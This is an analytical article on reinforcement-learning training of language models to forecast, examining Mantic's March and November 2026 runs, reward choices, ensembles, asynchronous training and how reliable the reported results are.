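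Leaving out the division may not be enough to guarantee calibration. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. They report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that rewarding the model on single outcomes failed in practice, although it should work in theory. Mantic gives no calibration figures for its March model. The model's gain on a logarithmic score is indirect evidence that it did not become badly overconfident, since a few forecasts close to 0% for events that happened would have erased the gain.

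### Why the Brier score, and why only eight rollouts

Mantic also tried the log score as a reward and found training less stable than with the Brier score. It suggests that the Brier score works better because it stays between 0 and 1, which makes the gradient estimates less variable. Suppose seven rollouts forecast 30%, one forecasts 1%, and the event happens. The 1% rollout has an advantage of −0.43 under the Brier score and −3.0 under the log score. One badly wrong forecast among 512 rollouts can therefore strongly influence a log-score update.

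Turtel and colleagues add that leaving out the division, which helps control outliers in other settings, is safer with the Brier score because its range is limited. But the log score can also work if its penalties are limited. Bereket and Leskovec used it successfully with forecasts restricted to between 1% and 99%, and Levy capped the penalty at −5. A capped log score might have worked for Mantic too, and it would have been closer to the log score Mantic used to judge the result.

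The Brier score also makes ties rare. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, all eight attempts at a hard problem may fail. They then have equal rewards and zero advantage, so the model learns nothing from them. Two forecasts on the same question get the same Brier score only if they give the same probability. This is unlikely with Mantic's tools, which calculate a probability from several curves and seldom produce a round number. Mantic could therefore use groups of eight without treating ties specially. In other projects, Turtel and colleagues drew four rollouts per question, Levy drew 16 or 32, and Thinking Machines' public forecasting recipe uses 32.

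### Correcting for two programs that disagree

Training uses one program to generate the rollouts and another to calculate the gradient. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The rollouts then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, so the gradient estimated from them is biased.

Small differences matter because they multiply over a long rollout. If the two programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token text differ by a factor of 2.7. In practice, the differences mostly go in both directions and partly cancel, but enough can remain to destabilise training.

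The standard remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each advantage by the ratio

w = π_train(o) / π_sample(o).

A rollout that the sampling program produces twice as often as the training program would gets half the weight, so the average matches what it would be if the training program had generated the rollouts. Mantic applied a correction of this kind to the advantages but did not publish the exact formula. It found a smaller mismatch between the two programs on Tinker, where one company runs both, than in the usual open-source setup, which combines separate packages.

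### The results

Mantic tested the model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's contest for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. It did not use a more recent contest, from autumn 2025, because strong and weak forecasters had scored more alike in it, which Mantic took as a sign of poorer questions. Training raised the model's score from 38.6, below every leading general-purpose model in the comparison, to 45.8, marginally above the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro.

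The version that Mantic trained without research or tools gained only three points and never reached 38.6, the score of the untrained model with both. Giving the model good information and a way to structure its answer therefore raised its score more than training it without them.

Mantic concludes that research and tools improve the model's starting performance and also make training more effective. This is plausible because, when a prompt contains no news, eight rollouts on the same question differ mainly in their general assumptions, such as how often governments do what they announce, so the reward can improve little else. When the prompt contains evidence, the model will interpret it better in some rollouts than in others, and the reward can reinforce the better interpretations.

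### How much a marginal lead is worth

The text of the March post doesn't give error bars or the number of test questions, but it refers to a public list of the questions. That same month, enjeeneer (2026), apparently the post's first author, Scott Jeen, posted a list on the code-sharing site GitHub that fits the description. It contains 113 questions, of which 25 resolved yes. The prediction times run from 21 April to 15 June 2025, and the deadlines fall nine days to ten weeks later.

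The list may not match the published scores exactly. Answering 18.8% to all 113 questions would earn 23.3 points, but Mantic reports 22.3 for that strategy. The difference may arise because Mantic followed Metaculus in giving less weight to some related questions in this contest.

Many of the questions are related. Five are about whether a struggling company will file for bankruptcy, five are about whether Elon Musk's satellite internet service will become available in a particular country, and four are about whether a government will set a date for an independence referendum. A model with a sound general view of corporate bankruptcy scores well on all five bankruptcy questions, so the list provides less evidence than 113 unrelated questions would.

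Even if all 113 questions were independent, a marginal lead would be very weak evidence that one model is better. The standard error is 3.8 points, assuming as before that the difference between two forecasters has a standard deviation of 40 points, so two equally good models would finish at least a point apart about four times in five. Metaculus' comparison of professionals and bots in the same contest was similarly uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval over 93 questions extended 8.6 points either side of the average, on a somewhat different logarithmic scale.

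The evidence for the seven-point gain from training is stronger, but under the same assumption the gain is still only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. The real standard error is probably smaller, because the versions before and after training read the same research and shared most of their knowledge, so their scores should differ less from question to question than those of unrelated models.

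The way Mantic chose the final version may also have inflated its score. Mantic plotted the score on the test questions throughout training, continued until it stopped improving, and mentions no separate validation set. If it used the test scores to decide which version to report, it would tend to pick one that had been lucky on those questions. With nine equally good saved versions, and luck moving each one's score by about a point, the best of the nine would look about 1.5 points better than it is. Gemini 3 Pro had only one try, so its score would not get this boost.

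Scores can change substantially between saved versions of a model, as they did when GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained with Thinking Machines' recipe. Its average reward on the validation questions was 0.825 after 16 updates, 0.806 after 48, 0.841 after 64 and 0.848 at the end. The rise between the 48th and 64th updates was two-thirds as large as the gain from the whole run.

The order of the top models in the March test is not meaningful, partly because the dates of Mantic's training and test questions overlap. The evidence supports a tie, and Mantic describes the trained model in its caption to the results as "on par with the best general models".

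### How other training runs compare

Several other projects have trained relatively small models to forecast and compared them with much larger ones. The measures differ, so scores can't be compared across rows of the table.

| Training run | Model | Training questions | Measure | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantic, March 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | Baseline score (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: marginally lower |
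| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202 |
| Thinking Machines recipe | GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 1 minus Brier score (higher is better) | 0.795 | 0.848 | Constant answer at the training set's yes rate: 0.771 |
| Levy | Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | Agreement with market prices (higher is better) | −0.975 | −0.305 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: −0.62 |

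Turtel and colleagues' run is the most similar to Mantic's. Their 14-billion-parameter model was given news headlines collected in advance and rewarded according to its Brier score. It trained on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. It saw them in date order and only once each, because on a second pass it would already have been trained on later events. Their test was much stronger than Mantic's. It used 1,265 questions, all with prediction times after the last training question had resolved.

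The best version, which averaged seven forecasts for each question, beat o1 by 0.011, which was barely significant by the usual test. Another version calculated the advantage as Mantic does, by subtracting the group average without dividing. It scored 0.192 and beat o1 by 0.010, which was not significant even with 1,265 questions. The Polymarket price at the time of the forecast scored 0.151, far better than both versions.

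Turtel and colleagues also found that some of the model's reasoning degenerated into broken sentences or a mixture of Chinese and English, a problem Mantic doesn't mention. A reward based only on the final probability doesn't encourage legible reasoning. They added penalties for foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Levy's results are less encouraging about learning from outcomes. One experiment used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, and treated each answer as a percentage chance. Levy rewarded one model for how close it came to the real answer. For another, Levy imitated a forecasting question by replacing the answer with 100, with that percentage chance, or otherwise with 0. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% right and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the correct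 format got about 67.5%, slightly more than the model trained on random outcomes. When Levy trained models on real questions that had resolved, they ended up answering 50% to everything.

Levy's method included the division by the standard deviation. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this and considers the outcome-based results weaker because of it. The division pushes answers away from the true percentage, so it could well explain the damage in the mathematics experiment. It is a less likely cause of the collapse to 50%, which is the opposite of overconfidence. Levy's explanation is that outcomes are too noisy for training on this scale. That fits the calculation for the group of eight, where 512 examples would not be enough to tell 25% from 20%, and Mantic had about twenty times as many questions.

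Levy did better by rewarding models for matching the current Polymarket price instead of the outcome. If the price is 30%, an answer of 30% always gets the highest reward, however the event turns out. After training on the 512 most heavily traded markets, small Qwen models agreed with the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that they learned to estimate what traders think, but not that they predict events better than Claude. Their advantage also depended on keeping the background information short, because Claude improved more than the small models when Levy supplied longer summaries.

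A much smaller experiment in autumn 2025 suggests that training may help with one type of question and not another. An independent developer used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train o4-mini on 344 questions, for $1,670, and entered it in a Metaculus contest. It averaged 14.6 points on nine numerical questions, against 9.3 for o4-mini without the fine-tuning, and −0.7 on 26 yes-or-no questions, against 2.4. The trained model also ran in a more complicated harness, and 35 questions are too few to separate the effects of training from luck, so the results are at most a reason to report the two types of question separately.

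### Where the gains stopped

Mantic's model stopped improving at about the level of the best general-purpose models, although training continued. Levy saw something similar on a smaller scale. Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights started from different scores but levelled off at about the same point. Levy concludes that the research summaries had become the limit, since a larger model can't use facts it wasn't given. All three sizes also made errors when a summary was wrong. In one case, a summary incorrectly described a ceasefire between Israel and Iran as broken in a way that settled the question, and the model's forecast was 100% when the market price was close to zero.

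The same limit may have applied to Mantic, since the reward could improve how the model read its stored summary but not what the summary contained. There are other possible explanations, such as a training set too small to correct finer errors. Mantic's proposed next steps cover both possibilities. They include search tools that the model could use during training, and more challenging questions.

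## Combining the trained model with others

The trained gpt-oss-120b only tied with the best general-purpose models, but it could still improve a combined forecast if it made different mistakes from theirs. So in March, Mantic also tested it in an ensemble, a weighted combination of several forecasts of the same question. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Mantic used an ensemble again in November, when its reward included a reference forecast from several frontier models.

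### When averaging helps

Suppose two events both happen, and two forecasters each gave the first a 90% chance and the second a 50% chance. Each forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.13. Their forecasts are identical, so averaging them also gives a score of 0.13.

Now suppose one forecaster said 90% and 50%, and the other said 50% and 90%. Each still scores 0.13, but their average is 70% for both events, which scores 0.09. On the baseline scale, averaging raises the score from 42.4 to 48.5, almost as much as Mantic's training run did.

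In the second case each forecast is 0.2 away from the average, and 0.2² = 0.04 is exactly the improvement in the Brier score. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Mantic's fuller account of its March ensemble test, give the general formula, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. If p̄ is the average of the forecasts pᵢ and y is the outcome, then

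(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The last term, the diversity of the forecasts, is never negative. The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the mean score of its members, but it can score worse than the best of them. If one forecaster says 80%, another says 20% and the event happens, the average of 50% scores 0.25, while the first forecaster scores 0.04. Diversity is high here only because the second forecaster is badly wrong. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extend the formula to the log score and other measures, and warn against maximising diversity for its own sake.

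Averaging works best when the models being combined are about equally good. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which models and people ranked business ventures. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than most of the others, and every ensemble tested, from the top three models to all 20, did worse than Gemini alone.

### How similar models' errors are

Suppose N forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of their average is then

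ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

times that of a single forecaster. If their errors are independent, averaging three of them removes two-thirds of the squared error. If not, a fraction ρ of the error remains however many forecasters join.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured this correlation for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average of 0.77. By the formula, averaging three such models would remove about 15% of the squared error, and averaging more would remove at most 23%. Spiro gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but it comes from earlier research on different questions.

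Some of this shared error is luck. If several forecasters gave an unlikely event its true probability and it then happened, their forecasts would all be too low by the same amount, so their errors would be perfectly correlated. The 0.77 figure therefore overstates how much the models share faults of judgment. It is still a fair guide to how little averaging can gain, because averaging can't remove bad luck either.

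These models are now old, and better ones may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on tasks other than forecasting. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this is also true of forecasting, ensembles will gain less as their members improve.

Thinking Machines' March post cites *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) as an earlier study of crowds of models. In late 2023, the researchers asked 12 models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and took the median forecast on each. These medians had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median forecasts of the tournament's 925 human participants.

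The difference was not significant, but 31 questions are too few to show that the two crowds were equally good. Schoenegger and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, and the models had beaten a constant answer of 50% by 0.05. The median did better than nine of the 12 models, but GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd. The models also shared a bias, which averaging cannot remove. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

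### Measuring disagreement

Mantic measured how far two models' predictions differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its building block is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is

KL(p‖m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

This is the amount of log score that a forecaster who believes p expects to lose by answering m instead. To compare two forecasts a and b, let m be the midpoint between them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of what the two forecasters would expect to lose by answering m:

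JS(a, b) = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m).

For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the midpoint is 45%. The first forecaster expects to lose 0.047 by moving there and the second 0.045, so the divergence is their average, 0.046. The divergence is zero when two forecasts are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when one is 0% and the other 100%. A gap of 30 percentage points produces a larger divergence near the ends of the scale. Between 5% and 35%, for example, it is 0.077.

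Both models' predictions are compared with the same outcome, so any difference between their predictions is also a difference between their errors. But the divergence doesn't show which model is closer to the truth, so Mantic considered it together with each model's score. GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's predictions differed little from Gemini 3 Pro's on average across the test questions. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the trained gpt-oss-120b scored about as well but differed more.

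### The best team of five

All five models received the same research on the 113 test questions, and each model made three forecasts per question. Mantic then looked for the best way to divide five samples (individual forecasts) per question among the models, with at most three from any one model. There are 101 ways to do this. It also looked for the best weights in two mixtures of three models.

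| Model | Samples in the best team | Weight in mix with GPT-5 | Weight in mix with Grok 4 | Points lost without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 56% | 48% | About 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 26% | 26% | Under 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 18% | – | Under 0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | – | 26% | About 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The best combination of models scored higher than any single model. In the first mixture, combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7 points.

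The last column of the table comes from Mantic's replaceability test. Mantic removed each model from the pool in turn, searched again for the best team among the remaining four, and subtracted that team's score from the original best score. The new search is important because another model may make up for the missing one. Removing GPT-5 barely lowers the best score, since Gemini 3 Pro makes similar predictions. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, although it had only the third-best score on its own, and the trained model was the second hardest.

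Mantic concludes that the trained model is as accurate as the frontier models "yet decorrelated from them". It is less clear whether training caused the difference. Aitchison and colleagues didn't include gpt-oss-120b from before training in their pool, so its predictions may already have differed from the other models'. Some of the useful disagreement could also come from leakage, since anything the model learned from its later training questions would move its predictions away from the other models' and toward the correct answers.

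To score a team, Aitchison and colleagues used the average of each model's three forecasts, even when the team included only one sample from that model. A team that actually used five single forecasts would vary more from run to run and would probably score a little lower.

### Weights chosen on the test questions

Mantic chose the weights using the same 113 questions it used to score the ensembles. Picking the best of 101 ensembles this way probably inflates the winner's score, as with picking the best of several saved versions of a model. The weights of the three-model mixtures have the same problem.

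A few surprising outcomes can decide which team wins. Suppose Grok 4 forecasts a 60% chance of an event, every other member forecasts 20%, and the event happens. Giving Grok a fifth of the weight raises the combined forecast from 20% to 28%, which adds 49 points to the score on that question, or 0.43 points to the average over 113 questions. Four questions like this would account for all of Grok's 1.7 points. If the event doesn't happen, including Grok lowers the score on that question by 15 points.

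The replaceability test cannot correct for this luck because its result is never negative. The best team drawn from all five models always scores at least as well as the best team drawn from four. A model gets a positive figure if it happened to help on these questions. If it happened to hurt, the best team leaves it out and it gets zero.

Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and treat the ranking as more reliable than the sizes of the effects. That is reasonable for Grok 4's first place, since the divergence, which doesn't depend on outcomes, also shows that its predictions were unusual. But the trained model, in second place, leads GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by only about half a point, and one or two questions could reverse that.

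### Choosing members and weights on separate data

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether the models to combine are chosen before or after their test scores are known. Peng, Luo and colleagues combined pairs of models using forecasts from ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting models. They learned each pair's weights on half of the questions and scored the pair on the other half. In 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in the group, but those pairs could be identified only from their test scores. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest model. The strongest model was also picked by its test score, which makes it harder to beat.

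With equal weights, only 6% of the pairs succeeded. Learned weights may have done better partly because they didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high. However, Peng and colleagues report that correcting the models individually doesn't generally explain the gains. Their random split of the data is another concern, because it could put closely related parts of one question on both sides. Adding more models helped little. The number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12 with teams of three and fell back to 11 with teams of four or five.

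Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, learned weights for 15 models on 160 questions and tested them on 94 that resolved later. This split by date is closer to how a forecaster would use an ensemble. The best weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. However, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so much of the improvement may have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get larger weights, while accuracy made almost no difference to the weights. With only 15 models, even the link with independence could be chance.

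Economists have long found that simple averages often beat carefully estimated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that weights estimated from data can be further from the ideal weights than equal weights are. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 training questions for each pair of weights. Mantic had 113 questions and five models, so equal weights would have been a safer starting point. The exact percentages in its mixtures probably mean little, because two combinations of the same models need very different weights before their accuracy differs meaningfully, according to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023).

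The simplest check would be to score the March team, unchanged, on new questions. Mantic could compare it with an equal average of all five models and with whichever single model scored best in March. If the team still beat both, its weights would reflect more than luck.

A developer can choose an ensemble's members and weights using questions that resolved before a cutoff date, fix them, and then test the ensemble on questions asked after that date. One way to choose the members is to start with the most accurate model and keep adding whichever model most improves the combined forecast. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports strong gains from a similar method, though the gains shrink when the models' errors are highly correlated. The questions used to choose members and weights must not come from the trained model's training set, because the model would look more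 accurate on them than it is and get too much weight.

If there are too few questions to split by date, the developer can set aside one group of related questions at a time, such as the five bankruptcy questions in Mantic's test. The developer uses the remaining questions to choose the ensemble's members and weights, scores the ensemble on the group set aside, and repeats this for every group. The weights may differ slightly each time, but the ensemble is never scored on questions that were used to choose its weights.

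## The November 2026 training run

Mantic's March model stopped improving. It could not add to the research it was given, and its reward depended entirely on single outcomes. In November, Mantic trained a model to do its own research and rewarded it partly for agreeing with an ensemble of frontier models.

### The model behind the agent

Mantic's November agent is a fine-tuned version of Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released on 5 November 2026, nineteen days before the post about the agent. Despite its name, the model is large, with 594 billion weights, about five times as many as gpt-oss-120b. It uses only 17 billion of them for each token because it is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many blocks, with a small router that picks a few blocks for each token. The processors still have to hold all the weights in memory, but they do only about 3% of the arithmetic that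 using every weight would take, which helps explain why the agent's forecasts are cheap.

Inkling 2 Small could work as an agent before Mantic trained it. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, using several harnesses and several ways of condensing sessions that grow too long. A forecaster that does its own research needs much the same skills, since it has to choose each step based on the last and keep track of what it has found. Mantic could therefore concentrate on teaching the model what to look for and how to turn what it finds into probabilities.

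In each rollout, the agent receives a question and tools for searching data as they stood at the prediction time, running code and submitting a probability distribution. On the question about vessels in the Persian Gulf, it might first look for the Japanese ministry's earlier counts, then check the news for signs that shipping companies were about to move their vessels. It could then simulate departures at different rates with a short program, and submit a distribution based on the results.

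One reward covers all of this. If the agent forecasts better in a rollout where it looked up the ministry's own figures than in one where it relied on newspaper reports, the update makes that search more likely, along with everything else the agent wrote in the same rollout. The update should leave out the text that the tools returned, or the model would also learn to imitate it. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, part of the Tinker manual, shows how to leave out the prompt. The user supplies an advantage for every token and sets it to zero for tokens the model shouldn't learn from. The same method works for search results.

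### Training without waiting for the slowest rollout

Mantic ran thousands of rollouts at once, and rollouts can finish at very different times. One question may take two searches, while another may take 15 minutes of reading. In synchronous training, the program collects a full batch of rollouts, updates the weights and only then starts the next batch. The whole system waits for the slowest rollout, leaving the processors that calculate the updates idle. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a single batch of 32,000-token rollouts from a 32-billion-weight model can take hours.

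Asynchronous training generates rollouts and updates the model's weights at the same time, on separate groups of processors. One group puts its finished rollouts in a store. The other takes them out, updates the weights and sends the new weights to the first group, without either group waiting for the other.

Generating batches and updating the weights at the same time can at most double the speed. If generating a batch takes S minutes and updating the weights takes L, a synchronous cycle takes S + L minutes. An overlapping cycle takes at least as long as the longer of the two, which is at least half of S + L. To triple the speed, the run must also stop waiting for slow rollouts.

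Suppose the system can run 512 rollouts at once. The average rollout takes 6 minutes, the slowest takes 15, and an update takes 3. Synchronous training waits for the slowest rollout before updating, so it needs 18 minutes per update. If a new rollout starts whenever an old one ends, 512 of them finish every 6 minutes on average and each update runs during that time, so training is three times as fast.

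These numbers are invented, but Mantic does report a threefold speed-up in its experiments. Other groups have measured somewhat smaller gains. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a 2.5-fold cut in training time on a task with many tool calls. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu et al., 2026) reports 2.4 times the throughput of synchronous training, and *COPC* (2026) reports steps about 1.7 times as fast. The tasks and baselines differ too much to rank these results, but a speed-up as large as Mantic's is plausible for an agent whose rollouts vary a lot in length.

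The drawback is that the rollouts come from out-of-date weights. In the example, two or three updates happen during a 15-minute rollout, so the model that learns from it differs slightly from the one that generated it. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters* calls Tinker's version "off-by-K" training, where the weights may be at most K updates old. Tinker doesn't change the weights in the middle of a rollout, so each rollout comes from a single version of the model.

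Tinker also offers a milder option, which starts calculating the update as soon as some of the rollouts are ready. It finishes the batch before changing the weights, so no rollout is out of date, but the next batch can't start until the slowest rollout has ended.

### What StableReinforce is for

The March run already had to correct for small numerical differences between the program that generated the rollouts and the program that used them to train the model. With asynchronous training, the two programs also have different weights. Importance sampling can correct for both differences in principle, but the ratios by which it multiplies the advantages can become extreme on long rollouts.

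Huang and colleagues found that a few rollouts with very large ratios dominate the update. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the ratios divided by the sum of their squares. If 511 rollouts have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 100, the effective sample size is 611² / 10,511, or about 36, so the program learns about as reliably from the 512 rollouts as it would from 36. Huang and colleagues therefore have the training program take smaller steps when the effective sample size is low.

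Search agents seem especially prone to this kind of failure. *COPC* compared several asynchronous methods on search tasks, and most of them collapsed late in training. A threefold speed-up would not help if the run collapsed near the end, so Mantic needed a method that would stay stable throughout.

The run used StableReinforce, one of the training formulas built into Tinker. REINFORCE, the basic method of reinforcement learning for language models, multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log probability by that rollout's advantage. In an update for Tinker users, Thinking Machines describes StableReinforce as a variant that keeps runs stable when the sampling model and the trained model diverge because of old weights or numerical differences. This claim is based on the company's own testing, and the feature is still in alpha, so its interface may change. StableReinforce probably saves little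 time itself, but it makes asynchronous training, which is the source of the speed, safe enough to use.

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier algorithm with the same name to train a model that judges answers to questions about images. That algorithm caps extreme ratios and discards any advantage more than three standard deviations from the average. It also divides advantages by their standard deviation, the step that makes forecasting models overconfident. Nothing links it to Tinker's version, so its formula doesn't show what Mantic ran.

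Specialists disagree about how to deal with the problem. Shen and colleagues argue that old weights are the easier part, because their effect changes smoothly and importance sampling can handle it. They attribute the rest of the problem to numerical differences between the two programs, which they remove by making both do exactly the same arithmetic. After this change, their training stayed stable for 20,000 updates, and their model learned tool use from rollouts that were 64 updates old.

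Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, also blames the numerical differences, specifically a small persistent bias that builds up with every step. Ryabinin considers it impractical to remove the differences entirely, because that would slow the generation of rollouts too much, and instead adds a term to the update that cancels the bias. Shen and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 8.7% on one model, so the effect may be smaller than Ryabinin assumes. Mantic couldn't have removed the differences anyway, since Thinking Machines controls the arithmetic on Tinker, so changing the training formula was the practical option.

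### Why a worse forecast often gets the higher reward

Faster training gives the model more rewards to learn from, but each one still contains a lot of luck. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. One rollout forecasts 80% and another forecasts 95%. Four times in five the event happens, and the overconfident rollout gets the higher log score. Its average lead is

0.8 × ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.2 × ln(0.05/0.20) = 0.137 − 0.277 = −0.14 nats.

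The 95% forecast scores better on most questions but worse on average, because it gains 0.17 nats when the event happens and loses 1.39 when it doesn't. It would take about 80 such questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

Mantic's simulation shows the same thing with a distribution of possible outcomes. The overconfident forecast won 60% of the time but trailed by 1.16 nats on average. A yes-or-no question can produce nearly the same figures. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who gives it 99% will beat one who gives it 60% in 60% of cases, but will trail by 1.18 nats on average.

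On numerical questions, overconfident forecasts are usually too narrow. Suppose the correct distribution is bell-shaped, and a forecast has the right centre but half the right width. Compared with a forecast of the right width, it puts twice the density on the centre, so it scores 0.69 nats higher if the outcome falls there. If the outcome is two standard deviations from the centre, it scores 5.3 nats lower. The narrow forecast scores higher about half the time, but its average score is 0.81 nats lower.

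In March, Mantic avoided such large penalties by rewarding the model with the Brier score, which can't exceed 1. But the Brier score is made for events that either happen or don't, and the November agent mostly answers with a distribution over numbers. So Mantic used the log score for this run and looked for another way to reduce the noise.

### Adding a reference forecast to the reward

Mantic ran an ensemble of frontier models through its harness on the training questions. The ensemble's answer to each question is the reference forecast, and the agent's reward depends on both this forecast and the real outcome. Let p(x) be the probability the agent gives to a value x, r(x) the probability in the reference forecast, and y the value that actually occurs. With a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the outcome, the reward is

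R = λ ln p(y) + (1 − λ) Σ r(x) ln p(x).

The sum is over all possible values and becomes an integral when the answer can be any number in a range. It equals the average log score the agent would get if the reference forecast were exactly right. It doesn't depend on what happened, so luck doesn't affect it for a given question and reference forecast.

To see what this reward teaches, let q(x) be the true probability of each value. Averaged over possible outcomes, the reward is

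Σ [λ q(x) + (1 − λ) r(x)] ln p(x).

This is the expected log score of a forecast p when the outcomes follow the distribution in square brackets. The log score is strictly proper, so the best answer is that distribution:

p(x) = λ q(x) + (1 − λ) r(x).

If the true chance of an event is 30%, the reference forecast is 20% and λ is 0.5, the best answer is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 20% = 25%. The table shows the rewards for four possible forecasts in this case. This value of λ is only for illustration.

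| Forecast | Outcome only: event happens | Outcome only: it doesn't | Outcome only: average | Mixed: event happens | Mixed: it doesn't | Mixed: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.639 | −1.05 | −0.36 | −0.570 |
| 25% | −1.39 | −0.29 | −0.617 | −0.95 | −0.40 | −0.562 |
| 30% | −1.20 | −0.36 | −0.611 | −0.87 | −0.44 | −0.569 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.795 | −0.67 | −0.88 | −0.815 |

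The bottom two rows show the main benefit. When the event happens, a reward based only on the outcome scores the bad 60% forecast 0.69 nats higher than the correct 30% forecast. The mixed reward reduces this misleading gap to 0.19 nats. When the event doesn't happen, the mixed reward still scores the 30% forecast well above the 60% forecast.

For any fixed forecast, only the first term of the reward varies with the outcome. Multiplying that term by λ multiplies its variance by λ², so a weight of 0.5 leaves a quarter of the variance. The second term adds information with no noise from the outcome. Without it, the lower variance would mean little, because halving any reward cuts its variance to a quarter without making it more informative. With outcomes alone, it takes about 39 questions like this one for a 30% forecast's average lead over a 60% forecast to reach twice its standard error, compared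 with five or six with the mixed reward.

### When the reference is wrong

However, the mixed reward biases the agent towards the frontier models' errors. In the example, forecasts of 30% and 20% earn almost the same average reward, although the true chance is 30%. The reward is good at correcting forecasts that are far from both the true chance and the reference, but much weaker at teaching the agent to depart from a reference that is slightly wrong.

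More questions reduce the effect of luck but not this bias, because the best answer under the reward remains a fraction 1 − λ of the way from the truth to the reference. A developer with few questions should therefore rely more on the reference, and one with a great many can rely mostly on outcomes. At λ = 0, outcomes would not affect the reward, and the model would learn to copy the ensemble. Levy's experiment with market prices worked this way, using the traders' forecast as the target.

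A model trained like this can still become better than its reference. In the example, answering 20% adds 0.028 nats to the average loss compared with answering the true 30%, while answering 25% adds 0.006. Moving halfway towards the truth removes more than three-quarters of the extra loss, because the extra loss shrinks faster than the error. This assumes the model can work out the truth from the evidence and the outcomes. If it can't, it may learn mostly from the second term.

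On numerical questions, the forecast with the highest reward mixes two probability curves instead of averaging their centres. If the evidence supports a narrow curve around 100 ships, the ensemble has a narrow curve around 140, and the two are weighted equally, the best forecast has a hump at each number and little probability at 120. This is reasonable when it is unclear which view is right. It is less reasonable when the ensemble has misread a figure, because the agent would then put half of its probability on the mistake.

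Using several models for the reference removes some of their individual mistakes, but not the ones they share. All the models also used Mantic's harness, so if its databases lack an important document, neither the agent nor the ensemble can find it. The mixed reward will probably also make the new agent less useful in an ensemble, even if it becomes more accurate on its own. The March model was useful in an ensemble partly because its forecasts differed from the frontier models', whereas the new agent is rewarded for agreeing with them.

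Leakage could also spoil the reference. If a frontier model's training text runs past a question's deadline, the model may reproduce the answer from that text and assign a probability close to 1 to whatever happened. The second term of the reward would then vary with the outcome almost as much as the first, and much of the noise would return. To prevent this, every model in the ensemble needs a knowledge cutoff earlier than the training questions.

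### As accurate as Fable 5.2, at a fifteenth of the cost

Mantic tested the agent on 200 numerical questions held out of training, all with prediction times after 15 September 2026, and measured accuracy by mean log score. Thinking Machines reports that the agent was roughly as accurate as Fable 5.2 at its medium setting and 15 times cheaper per forecast. The post also calls the agent "Pareto-optimal", meaning no other model in the comparison was both cheaper and more accurate.

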